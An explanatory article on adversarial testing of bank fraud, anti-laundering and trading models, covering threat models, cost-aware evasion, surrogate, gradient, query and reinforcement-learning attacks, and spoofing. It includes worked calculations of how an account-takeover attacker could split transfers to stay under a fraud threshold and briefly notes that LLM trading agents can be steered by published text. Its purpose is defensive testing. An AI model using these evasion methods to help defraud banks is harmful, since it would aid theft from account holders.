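# Adversarial attacks on fraud-detection and trading models: testing, defence and risks to financial stability

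## How fraud, laundering and trading models reach a decision

Banks and trading firms make many routine decisions with machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past records instead of following rules written by a person. These models score card payments for fraud, identify customers who may be laundering money, and predict share price movements. In each case, someone profits when the model is wrong and can often influence the data it receives. For example, a fraudster chooses how much to spend and where, and a trader chooses which orders to show the market. Researchers call the deliberate use of this influence an adversarial attack. Most early work on such attacks concerned image recognition, and Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, argue that it is not easy to apply to fraud, where the data are subject to stricter rules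 and arrive in a stream.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts global losses from card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that $3.1 trillion in illicit funds passed through the financial system in 2023. That estimate is bound to be rough, since most laundering is never detected.

### A card payment, from message to label

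Suppose that someone spends £180 at an online electronics shop at two in the morning (an invented case, like every worked example below). The bank receives only the card number, the amount, the time, the kind of merchant, the country, and whether the card was physically present. These details are weak evidence on their own, because a £180 purchase may be ordinary for one customer and very unusual for another. So the bank's system looks up the card's history and computes features, the numbers that the model takes as its input. In this case, the card has made four payments in the last hour, the amount is four times the customer's average over the past month, and the customer has never bought from this shop before. Lunghi and colleagues point out that fraud detection usually relies on such aggregates of many transactions, so when a fraudster takes over an account, the aggregates also include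 the customer's earlier transactions.

The features then go to the model, very often a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no checks. One might check whether the card has made more than three payments in the last hour and, if so, whether the amount exceeds three times the average. The results determine a small number that raises or lowers the suspicion. Training builds the trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by earlier ones. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If the total for the £180 payment is 1.2, the score is 0.77. Zeng and colleagues describe boosted trees as a common production choice for this kind of data. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that gradient boosting was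 the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of the AI uses that firms reported.

To turn a score into a decision, the bank sets an alert threshold, the level above which it blocks a payment or sends it for review. For example, it might block anything above 0.90 and send anything between 0.70 and 0.90 to an analyst. The £180 payment would then go to the analyst, who would text the customer or let it through.

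A bank can find out whether a payment was fraudulent only after the model has made its decision. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder may notice it on a statement and dispute it, perhaps weeks later. Only then does the bank label the payment as fraud, and the next version of the model can learn from that label. If nobody complains, the bank treats the payment as legitimate, so a fraud missed by both the model and the cardholder enters the training data as honest spending. When the bank blocks a payment, no money leaves the account and no dispute follows, so the bank cannot be sure the model was right unless the customer confirms whether they attempted the payment.

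### Counting errors when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of payments a model classifies correctly, is nearly useless for grading a fraud-detection model because fraud is so rare. In a public dataset of 284,807 card payments that Zeng and colleagues include in their benchmark, 0.17% are fraudulent. At that rate, a model that approves every payment is right 99.83% of the time but stops no fraud.

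Two other measures look only at the part that matters. Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent. Recall is the share of all frauds that the model flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Flag payments scoring above | Payments flagged | Frauds among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (flag nothing) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.83% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 85 | 85% | 50% | 99.90% |
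| 0.70 | 400 | 136 | 34% | 80% | 99.70% |
| 0.50 | 1,530 | 153 | 10% | 90% | 98.61% |

At a threshold of 0.70, the model catches four in five frauds, but its accuracy is lower than that of a model that flags nothing. It also raises 264 false alarms, which affect only about 0.26% of honest payments but make up two thirds of the analysts' workload.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the trade-off in one number. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A rough estimate of the area multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds the results: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.54. The last tenth of the frauds would add almost nothing. A perfect model scores 1. A model that ranks payments at random scores roughly the fraud rate, here 0.0017, so a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without that rate. On the loan-default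 data in the same benchmark, where 20% of cases are positive, random ranking would score about 0.20.

If fraudsters find a way to push 34 of those 136 detected frauds below the 0.70 threshold, recall falls from 80% to 60%, but accuracy falls only from 99.70% to 99.67%, too small a change to notice on a dashboard. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 88% of firms using AI said they monitored "accuracy, precision, recall and sensitivity", but the survey grouped these metrics together, so it doesn't show how many firms monitor recall. PR-AUC can also obscure a loss of recall because it averages over thresholds that the bank will never use, so a tester also needs to measure recall at the working threshold.

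### Monitoring customers for laundering

In anti-money-laundering monitoring, a bank screens its customers' transactions for signs that the customers are disguising the origin of criminal money. Practitioners shorten "anti-money-laundering" to AML, which is also the usual abbreviation for adversarial machine learning. Textbooks divide laundering into three stages: placement, which brings the money into the financial system; layering, which moves it around until its trail is hard to follow; and integration, which spends it on legitimate purchases.

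A single payment seldom reveals laundering, so the monitoring system tracks how much money enters and leaves an account over days or months, and how many different people send or receive it. International standards require banks to monitor transactions and report suspicions but let them choose the method. Östman and colleagues, several of whom work at the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, write that most systems in practice consist of rules. A rule might raise an alert when an account receives money from more than ten strangers in a week and passes nearly all of it on within a day. An analyst then reads the alert and either closes it or files a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

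That report is usually the closest thing the bank gets to a label, but it is unreliable. It records what an analyst suspected, which may be subjective or mistaken, and confirmed cases are rare. The bank also sees only its own part of the network. When money moves through accounts at three banks, each bank may see only an ordinary customer who received a transfer and made another. Criminals exploit this and also imitate honest patterns. Many accounts paying into one can be a laundering ring or a landlord collecting rent. Östman and colleagues cite one estimate that puts the success rate of anti-money-laundering efforts as low as 0.2%. Even before anyone attacks it, a laundering detector therefore starts from a much weaker position than a card-fraud model, and testers have far fewer reliable labels to measure it against.

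### Trading models and the order book

An exchange keeps a limit order book for each share traded there, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell by price and quantity. A trader who sends a limit order sets the worst price they will accept, and the order stays in the book until someone takes it. A market order trades immediately with the best offers in the book.

Suppose buyers in an order book are bidding for 400 shares at £100.00 and 600 at £99.99, while sellers are offering 200 at £100.02 and 500 at £100.03. The spread, or gap between the best prices, is 2p, and the midpoint is £100.01. A trader who wants 300 shares immediately buys all 200 at £100.02 and another 100 at £100.03. The purchase raises the price, because the lowest remaining offer is now £100.03.

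A trading model that uses the order book computes features from it, much as a fraud model does from a card's history. One common feature is the imbalance between the queues at the best prices, (buyers − sellers)/(buyers + sellers). Before the trade, the imbalance was (400 − 200)/(400 + 200), or 0.33, and a model may have learned that a surplus of waiting buyers tends to precede a price rise. The model predicts the next price movement, and the trading system buys only if the predicted gain exceeds the cost of trading, so this decision also depends on a threshold. The label is whether the price actually moved, which is known within seconds.

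But anyone with access to the exchange can add to the queue. One new order for 600 shares at £100.00 raises the imbalance from 0.33 to 0.67 without any shares trading, and its sender can cancel it a moment later. This makes it possible to mislead others by placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, which is called spoofing.

Slower models use a series of past prices, often together with trading volumes, and recalibrate as new prices come in. Other models use news. An older design turns each headline into a number, say −0.8 for a company that cuts its profit forecast, and feeds that number to a trading rule. A newer design is the trading agent, a system built on a large language model that reads market information and decides on trades or places them. Anyone who can publish text that the agent will read can influence its input.

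### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give the wrong answer an attacker wants. In a photograph, the attacker can change a few pixels in a way no human would notice. The attacker has less freedom with payments, because an amount cannot be negative and a bank can reject a record that breaks its database rules before any model scores it.

Evasion means changing the inputs to a finished model so that it misjudges them. Poisoning means corrupting the data used to train or recalibrate a model, so that the model itself is wrong. Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the main danger in fraud detection. They argue that outsiders generally cannot reach the training set, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the huge number a payment system processes. This argument is good for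 a large card processor but weaker where confirmed cases are scarce, as in laundering, because a few wrong labels then matter more. It hardly applies to a trading model that recalibrates on market prices, since every participant's orders are already part of its data.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will lower the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's answers. Some black-box methods need the score, while others need only the decision and so suit a card fraudster who learns only whether a payment went through. The attacker can also train a surrogate model that imitates the target and prepare the attack on that, because an input that fools one model often fools another. Many real cases are grey-box,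 meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge. A former employee, for instance, may know which features a bank uses but not how the model weighs them. A bank can always run white-box tests on its own model, which is useful because an attack that fails with full knowledge is unlikely to succeed with less, provided the test was competent.

A missed fraud is an evasion only if the fraudster chose the amount, the timing or the merchant because of how the model would respond. A thief who empties a stolen card as fast as possible may go undetected simply because the model is imperfect. The distinction is blurred because Lunghi and colleagues count mimicry (making a fraud resemble normal behaviour) as a simple form of adversarial attack, and criminals were doing that long before banks used fraud-detection models.

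A model can also get worse through drift, without anyone trying to deceive it. Customers shop more online or travel in August, and a model trained on last year's behaviour no longer fits them as well. Östman and colleagues list the natural evolution of transaction networks and the adaptation of criminals as separate difficulties. The two can look identical on a chart of monthly recall, but they need different remedies. Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for drift, but an opponent who has adapted once can also adapt to the retrained model, and frequent retraining on unverified labels gives that opponent a way to influence the training data.

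### How widely UK firms use these models

The best recent evidence on adoption is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's fourth survey on the subject, run with the Financial Conduct Authority and published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The share of all respondents using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators warn that the surveys are not fully comparable because their sample and scope changed.

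Most of this AI has little to do with fraud or trading. Wraight (2026) notes in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that operations and IT accounted for about 31% of the systems that firms reported, and no other area for more than 11%. Firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning that an error would have serious consequences for the business. Ten firms held 43% of all the systems, so a percentage of firms is a poor guide to where the models are.

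In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of 118 firms, 33% were using AI to detect fraud and a further 31% expected to within three years. The firms also listed combating fraud and money laundering among the areas where AI already helped them most. The share using AI to detect fraud has very probably risen in the two years since.

Of the firms that completed the 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Trading can still be automated without AI agents. Conventional algorithms have sent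 orders automatically for decades, and most of them are not counted as agents.

The survey also found that outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported systems and 53% of the highly material ones, up from 35% in 2024. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, while 24% claimed it of the systems they had bought, and that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. A bank that buys its fraud model this way may know little more about how it works than a fraudster does. Unless the contract gives the bank access to the model, it can run only black-box tests.

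## Stating what an attacker can change, see and afford

An attack's 80% success rate against a fraud model is hard to interpret without knowing what the test let the attacker do, because an attacker who could rewrite every feature would beat almost any model. Testing therefore begins with a threat model, a written description of the attacker. For a financial model, it should state the attacker's goal, which features they can alter, what they know about the system, how many attempts they get, what each change costs them and what they gain from a success.

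An attacker usually wants the bank to approve a fraudulent payment, but Lunghi and colleagues mention other goals. Some attackers provoke false positives to stop a system from doing its normal work, and others try to extract sensitive training data from a model. A test that counts only missed frauds would not reveal either weakness.

### Why a small change is the wrong limit

Research on images limits the attacker to changes that nobody would notice. If *x* is the original input and *x′* the altered one, the distance between them must satisfy ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a small number that the tester picks. In one common version, each feature may change by up to ε. This suits images because pixels all share one scale, and making a picture slightly brighter doesn't change what it shows.

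Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that the rule makes little sense for a table of payments. In their example of a $200 payment from an Android phone, nobody can say whether changing the amount to $201 or the phone to an iPhone is imperceptible. It also matters little, because a fraudster who raises the amount to $2,000 and still gets approval has succeeded, however conspicuous the change. A small distance between two records can also hide a large difference in meaning. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, point out that if a loan applicant's status is switched from "employed" to "unemployed", only one field changes but the record describes a much riskier borrower.

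Requiring an attacker's changes to be imperceptible also assumes that someone will look at them. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) note in *FRAUD-RLA* that investigators examine only the few transactions the system marks as most suspicious, so a fraudster who gets past the automatic check does not need to fool a person.

Researchers still use the old limit, partly because it makes models easy to compare. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to credit and fraud models but keeps fields such as date of birth fixed. Zeng and colleagues let each standardised feature move by up to 0.1, and describe this as a stress test that does not model the attacker's costs. If a bank's payments had a standard deviation of £250, that limit would let the attacker change an amount by at most £25, though few real fraudsters would keep to such small changes.

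### Limits set by cost and profit

Kireev and colleagues replace distance with money. Let *c*(*x*, *x′*) be the cost of turning the original record into the altered one, and let ε be the attacker's budget. The attacker looks for any feasible record that the model misjudges and that satisfies

*c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε.

The total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. For IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 online payments, Kireev and colleagues put the cost of changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the type of payment card at $20. They took the card figure from darknet markets. An attacker with a $10 budget can therefore change the device type and email domain but not the card type.

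A fixed budget treats a $25 fraud and a $500 fraud alike, although a criminal would spend more to secure the larger one. The second limit allows for this. If *g*(*x′*) is the gain from a successful attack, the attacker's profit, which the paper calls utility, is

*u*(*x′*) = *g*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*),

and the attacker goes ahead only if *u*(*x′*) ≥ τ, the smallest profit worth the trouble. When the changes leave the gain as it was, this becomes *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *g*(*x*) − τ, which is a budget that grows with the prize. With τ at $10, the attacker will spend at most $15 on the $25 fraud, too little for a new card, but up to $490 on the $500 one.

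On the payments data, attacks within the cost limit made an average profit of roughly $10 to $125 each, depending on which undefended model they targeted. TabNet, a neural network built for tables, did worst, and the attack could turn nearly every test record into a successful adversarial example.

To test what happens when a defender assumes the wrong kind of attacker, Kireev and colleagues trained some models to withstand attackers with a fixed budget and others to withstand attackers who seek a profit. On a set of home-loan applications, fixed-budget training gave little protection against profit-seekers, and one of the models trained that way let them make more profit than before. Training against profit-seekers worked better against them and about as well as fixed-budget training against attackers with fixed budgets. A defender who doesn't know which kind to expect should therefore plan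 for profit-seekers.

An attacker's success rate can be a poor measure of the money stolen. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) simulated attackers who knew nothing about the bank's detector and aimed to make 1,600 fraudulent transfers. Against a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, 63% of the transfers they sent got through at €2,500 each, and the thefts came to about €0.65 million. At €15,000 each, 62% got through, and the thefts came to about €8.1 million.

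A weakness of this approach is that someone has to estimate the attacker's costs. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, interviewed experts and set relative costs on a scale up to 100. They assigned 3 to disguising the network connection, 4 to disguising the location, up to 18 to shifting the time, up to 26 to altering the amount and 49 to switching to a different card, but they call these values illustrative. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on costs, since a model that withstands an attacker who pays $5 for a card also withstands one who pays $20. They concede, though, that their defences also depend on estimates of the attacker's budget and gains.

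The tester should spend the most effort looking for cheap changes that the threat model has left out. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found that the cheapest permitted change still available determined how well a detector held up, for every feature set and type of model it tested. The paper studied phishing pages, but the same reasoning applies to payments. If a ten-cent change is enough to evade detection, it makes no difference whether a card costs $20 or $40.

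### Mutable features and feasible records

The cost of a change matters only if the attacker can make it. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models that use tabular data (only five focused on finance), describe three constraints. The attacker cannot change some fields. Each remaining field must hold a permitted value, so an age cannot be 140 and a card cannot be half Visa and half Mastercard. Related fields must also agree, so a total debt must equal the sum of its parts. An adversarial example is feasible if it satisfies all three constraints.

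To find the mutable features, a tester can check who supplies each input. A borrower states their income and loan purpose, for example, but a credit bureau supplies the repayment record. Kireev and colleagues roughly estimate how much a model depends on mutable features by blanking them out and retraining it. On the payments data, this cut accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. On the home loans data, where the attacker could alter 28 of the 33 features, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%. Guessing would have scored 50.1%, so most of the loan model's modest advantage over guessing came from features an applicant could change.

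An altered record must be valid, and the attacker must be able to make the changes. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of each requirement. On the IEEE-CIS payments data, an attack that repaired invalid records but could alter any feature found an average of 93.7 valid records that changed the model's decision. When the researchers froze the features a payer could not control, only 4.3 remained. On loans from the lender Lending Club, the same restriction raised the count from 2,071 to 2,832. The number of changed decisions hardly changed, but about a quarter of the altered records had broken a rule before the freeze, and none did afterwards. Borrowers can change fields that the loan model relies on, whereas payers cannot change most of the useful signal in the payments data.

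### The payment and the features computed from it

A fraudster chooses the payment, but the model's inputs also include counts, sums and averages that the bank computes from the account's history. Carminati and colleagues point out that the standard attack methods alter these computed features directly, often producing combinations that no real payment could. For example, an attack might set the day's number of transfers to three but leave the day's total equal to the current payment, which would require the other two transfers to be for zero.

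A sound test alters the payment and recomputes the features, because this is much simpler than working backwards from a feature value to the transactions that would produce it. Melo and colleagues give the example of a count of a card's transactions in the last 24 hours. To raise it from 5 to 12, someone would have to move several other transactions into that window, which would change other features too. Working forwards, if a card has spent 1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of 100, cutting that payment to 50 makes the total 1,150.

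It is often impossible to tell from public data what an attacker could change. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) describes a successful attack on a card-fraud model in which 28 anonymised features each shifted by about 2.2, while the amount and the time barely changed. Those features are statistical mixtures of original fields that the published data do not identify, so nobody can tell what a cardholder would have to do to change them, or whether that is possible. The result shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs, but not whether a fraudster could exploit that.

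### A worked example

Consider a bank that scores transfers with an invented formula:

*z* = −4 + 0.004 × amount + 1.5 (if the device is new) + 1.2 (if the payee is new) + 0.9 × earlier transfers that day.

The bank flags a transfer when *z* is above 0, and it treats a device or payee as new throughout its first day. An attacker has taken over a customer's account and wants to send £700 from a new device to a new payee.

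| Transfer | Earlier transfers that day | *z* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £700 | 0 | 1.5 | flag |
| £300 | 0 | −0.1 | approve |
| another £300 | 1 | 0.8 | flag |

The attacker can get a first transfer through by cutting the amount, but that transfer then becomes part of the account's history and adds 0.9 to the next score. The largest first transfer that passes is £325, and the largest that can follow it is £100. A third would score at least 0.5 however small it was. Because the attacker cannot undo this history, they can get no more than £425 from this account in a day, however they split the money.

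The tester can value the other features in the same way. If the attacker could use the customer's own phone, the 1.5 would disappear and four transfers could pass, of £700, £475, £250 and £25, for a total of £1,450. Control of the phone is therefore worth up to £1,025 a day, which the tester can compare with the cost of obtaining it. Paying someone the customer has paid before would remove the 1.2, but the money would go to the customer's landlord, so the attacker would gain nothing by changing this feature.

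The cap applies to one account for one day, so an attacker can return once the count restarts at midnight. This is a reason to count over a week or a month as well. Melo and colleagues also warn that switching to another stolen card resets the history features, and in their tests this was among the most effective changes. In the invented bank, a second stolen account yields another £425. If an account costs £60 and the attacker wants a profit of at least £100 from each, the bank would have to lower the cap below £160 to make the attack unattractive.

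A more flexible model may not have a cap. In simulated card payments, Lunghi and colleagues tested an attack that learned only from whether each payment went through. Across 4,000 attempts against a random forest, it succeeded 75% of the time when it controlled every feature, but 28% when it could not control the histories of the card and the shop's terminal. Against a neural network, it succeeded 89% of the time with full control and 97% without control of the histories. The invented formula adds 0.9 for every earlier transfer regardless of the other inputs, while the relationships learned by a neural network can allow a harmless-looking amount to outweigh a suspicious history. A bank that relies on history features has to measure whether its model gives them enough weight.

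### What the attacker knows, and how many tries they get

Carminati and colleagues list five things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and the victim's past transactions. The last has no counterpart in image recognition. Their attacker has a month of the victim's transactions, obtained by infecting the customer's device or phishing for the bank login. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues object that getting this history is much harder than stealing a card and would limit the number of victims. They divide a transaction's features into those the attacker controls, such as the amount, those the attacker knows but does not control, such as the card number, and those hidden from the attacker, such as the card's history.

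The right assumption depends on the crime. Someone who has logged in to a bank account can read the statement, but someone who has bought a card number usually can't. In the worked example, if the real customer had already made a transfer that morning, the attacker's first £300 would score 0.8 and be flagged. Only an attacker who could see the account would know to expect this. Other kinds of knowledge may help the attacker less than expected. Carminati and colleagues found that giving the attacker more of it did not significantly raise the success rate until the attacker knew everything.

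Testers most easily forget to state how many tries the attacker gets. Kireev and colleagues let their attacker freely look up the model's score for any record, and allowed up to 100,000 search steps on the payments data. A card fraudster, however, has to test the system with real payments, each of which can use up a stolen card. Lunghi and colleagues explained in 2023 that even an approval is weak evidence, because an investigator may block the card later and the bank may update its model before the fraudster has learned anything. They leave open how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. A bank that overestimates the attacker may give up accuracy to stop an unlikely attack, and so raise more false alarms or miss more ordinary fraud.

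For the invented bank, the finished threat model might read as follows:

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal | Move money out of customers' accounts without a flag |
| Can change | Amount and time of each transfer; payee, among accounts the attacker controls |
| Cannot change | Earlier transfers; the bank's recognition of the device as new |
| Knows | The features and the customer's statement, but not the formula's weights |
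| Tries | Five accounts for one day; a flag freezes the account |
| Cost | £60 per account |
| Gain | The total of approved transfers; the attacker wants at least £100 profit per account |

These entries limit the loss to £2,125, or £425 for each of five accounts. The attacker keeps £1,825 of that after paying for the accounts. An attacker who has to guess the weights would probably get less. A reviewer who thinks criminals can buy fifty accounts, or operate the customer's phone, can change that entry and recalculate the loss.

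## Testing a payment-fraud model for evasion

A tester takes frauds that the fraud model currently catches and looks for changes, within the limits of the threat model, that would get them approved. Nobody can try every change, so the result depends on the search method, and a search may find nothing because the method was poor. A tester can follow the fraud model's gradient, prepare attacks on a surrogate model and try them on the real one, or query the real model repeatedly. The choice depends on how much access the tester has and whether the model has a usable gradient.

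### Following the gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature, that give how fast the model's output changes when that feature changes slightly. In the invented bank's formula above, every extra pound adds 0.004 to *z*, so the slope for the amount is 0.004 everywhere. In a neural network the slopes differ from record to record, but anyone who has the network's parameters can calculate them all at once. The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

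*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*)).

Here *J* is the loss, which measures the model's error on the correct label, ∇*J* is its gradient, and ε is the largest change allowed to any feature. For a fraudulent payment, increasing the error means lowering the fraud score. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead, recalculating the gradient after each one and bringing any feature that has moved further than ε back to that limit.

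A badly configured test can make an attack that takes many small steps look weaker than one that takes a single large step, when it should do at least as much damage. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that recognises phishing links. Its accuracy, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, was 0.610 under the single-step attack and 0.725 under the ten-step one. Each of the ten steps was 0.01 long, so together they could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the unexpected result to this setting.

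A stronger attack can also show that a model is less robust than an earlier test suggested. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tested neural networks with CAPGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size and repairs records that break the data's rules. One network classified 93.6% of a set of web addresses correctly with no attack and 91.9% under an earlier gradient attack designed for tables. Under CAPGD, its accuracy fell to 10.9%. They concluded that gradients alone were not enough and added a slower search to attack the records on which CAPGD failed.

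Gradient attacks don't work directly on the boosted trees that many banks use. If a tree checks whether an amount exceeds £500, it treats £700 and £699 identically. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction towards the drop at £500. A gradient attack on XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, leaves the record unchanged and makes the model look perfectly robust. Zeng and colleagues do not count such runs as evidence. To test trees, a bank needs a surrogate model or repeated queries.

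### Preparing attacks on a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the attack on a surrogate model and then tries it on the real system. The attacker needs gradients only from the surrogate, can train it on whatever similar data they can get, and uses up no stolen accounts while preparing.

Carminati and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2020, using 548,833 real transfers from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15, all from a banking group. The data contained no frauds, so they added synthetic ones, about 1% of the total, modelled on known schemes. They trained six detectors on the newer transfers and set each to flag the most suspicious 1%, roughly what a bank's analysts can inspect. The attacker, who knew nothing about the detector, trained a random forest on the older transfers. For each victim, the attacker fixed an amount, listed promising times and computed the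 features from a month of the victim's history, so every attack was a transfer that someone could actually make. The attacker then sent only the transfers that the random forest classified as legitimate.

These are the results for transfers of €2,500, of which the surrogate approved 58.5%:

| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Transfers that passed, averaged over victims | Transfers that passed, out of all sent | Victims with at least one flag |
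|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 28% | 93% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80% | 54% | 69% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 68% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Autoencoder with random forest | 89.7% | 54% | 15% | 100% |
| Banksealer, in use at the bank | 11.5% | 95% | 92% | 6% |

Dividing the money stolen by €2,500 gives the number of successful transfers, which can then be expressed as a share of all transfers sent. For the better detectors, this share is much lower than the published average, because that average gives a victim of one successful transfer as much weight as a victim of twenty attempts. The published average for the random forest is 63%, but only about 260 of the 936 attempts (28%) succeeded. A bank that freezes an account at the first flag would lose even less, since the calculation also counts transfers sent after the detector had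 flagged an earlier one.

Each detector's performance before the attack matters as much. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the invented bank's formula does, was already missing more than half the frauds, so its complete failure under attack is no surprise. The random forest had missed only about 4%, so nearly all of its losses came from the attack. When the attacker had a perfect copy of the random forest, every transfer they sent passed, and they stole €1.6 million instead of €0.65 million.

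Carminati and colleagues also tried three standard gradient attacks on the computed features. The most successful fooled a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of its altered records also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. *Foe for Fraud* reports a much higher transfer rate. It attacked a logistic regression with full knowledge of the model, using the anonymised public card payments. A random forest then misclassified 34 of the 36 successful examples (94%).

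The size of the changes probably explains much of the gap. The most successful gradient attack in the Italian bank study changed one feature at a time and could stop soon after the neural network misclassified the record. That leaves the record just past the network's decision boundary, and perhaps well short of the forest's. *Foe for Fraud* shifted every feature by 2.2, which in its published example was more than the original value of 22 of the 28 anonymised features. As noted above, nobody can check whether a cardholder could produce such a record.

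In the attack on the logistic regression, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56 as ε rose to 2.2, then stayed at 0.56 however large ε became. The paper suggests that this is because very large changes make records unrealistic. But in a logistic regression, each step in the attack's direction lowers *z* by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a large enough ε should get every fraud approved. One possible cause is rounding. If a fraud's score is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the calculated error and the gradient are both zero, and the attack never changes the record. A tester who sees recall level off like this should check the attack for faults before concluding that the model resists it.

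### Searching with repeated queries

In a query attack, the attacker changes a record, submits it to the model, and uses the output to choose the next change. All query attacks can be run on tree-based models, but some are poorly suited to them.

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient by nudging each feature slightly and measuring how the score changes. On a tree, the nudge usually leaves the score unchanged. Square Attack makes larger random changes to groups of features and keeps any that help, so it can cross a tree's split threshold. Rajhans and Khawarev compared the two on an XGBoost model for phishing links. Averaged over the same range of budgets, the model's accuracy was 0.98 under ZOO, the same as with no attack, and 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO used about 980 queries per record at each budget, while Square Attack used only 150. Running ZOO for 200 steps instead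 of 20 made no difference.

These were single runs on 300 cybersecurity records, with no check that the altered records were valid. But any boosted-tree model, including a bank's, has the flat steps that made ZOO fail.

A query attack also needs the correct alert threshold. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) showed how much the threshold matters when the two classes are unequal in size. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, they trained XGBoost on 1,000 German loan applications, treated the rejected ones as frauds, and set the threshold at 0.192. Three standard attacks (ZOO and two decision-based methods, Boundary and HopSkipJump) all had a 0% success rate. The attack software used a threshold of 0.5, so it stopped once a score fell below 0.5, while the model was still rejecting the application. With the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded on all 82 applications the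 model had correctly rejected.

At that point, 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible, such as fractions in yes-or-no fields. Cartella and colleagues then corrected invalid values and froze four fields, including age and credit history, and the attacks still succeeded every time. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account cut the score from 0.275 to 0.127. Whether an applicant could do this depends on the lender, because a bank that holds the account already knows its status.

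ZOO succeeded completely here but failed on phishing links. The likely reason is that Cartella and colleagues preferred small changes but set no fixed limit on them, so the attack could alter the results of many more of the trees' checks.

Cartella and colleagues also used a surrogate model to prepare 44 fraudulent transactions, which they submitted to an unidentified production system. The system gave 35 of them lower scores than the originals and automatically accepted six (13.6%). Such evidence from a system in actual use is rare. The surrogate attacks had aimed to only just cross a threshold, and the researchers expect that aiming for a lower score would get more transactions accepted.

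### An attacker that learns from each payment

The query attacks above assume that the attacker can practise on the model without penalty, which a card fraudster cannot do. Lunghi and colleagues designed their attack, FRAUD-RLA, around this limit. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In each round, the program receives the card features that the attacker knows and chooses values for the features the attacker controls, such as the amount, by drawing at random from a learned distribution. An approval earns a reward of 1 and a refusal earns 0, and the program then adjusts the distribution to favour whatever worked. It has no access to the model's internals, its scores or any training data.

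The main test used simulated card payments and a detector that combined a machine-learning model with a rule that rejected extreme values. For comparison, a simpler mimicry attack copied the statistical pattern of 1,000 or more genuine payments. The figures below are averages from the first attempt onwards. "No histories" means the attacker neither knew nor controlled the card's or the terminal's history.

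| Target and attacker's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest, no histories | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, all features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network, no histories | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

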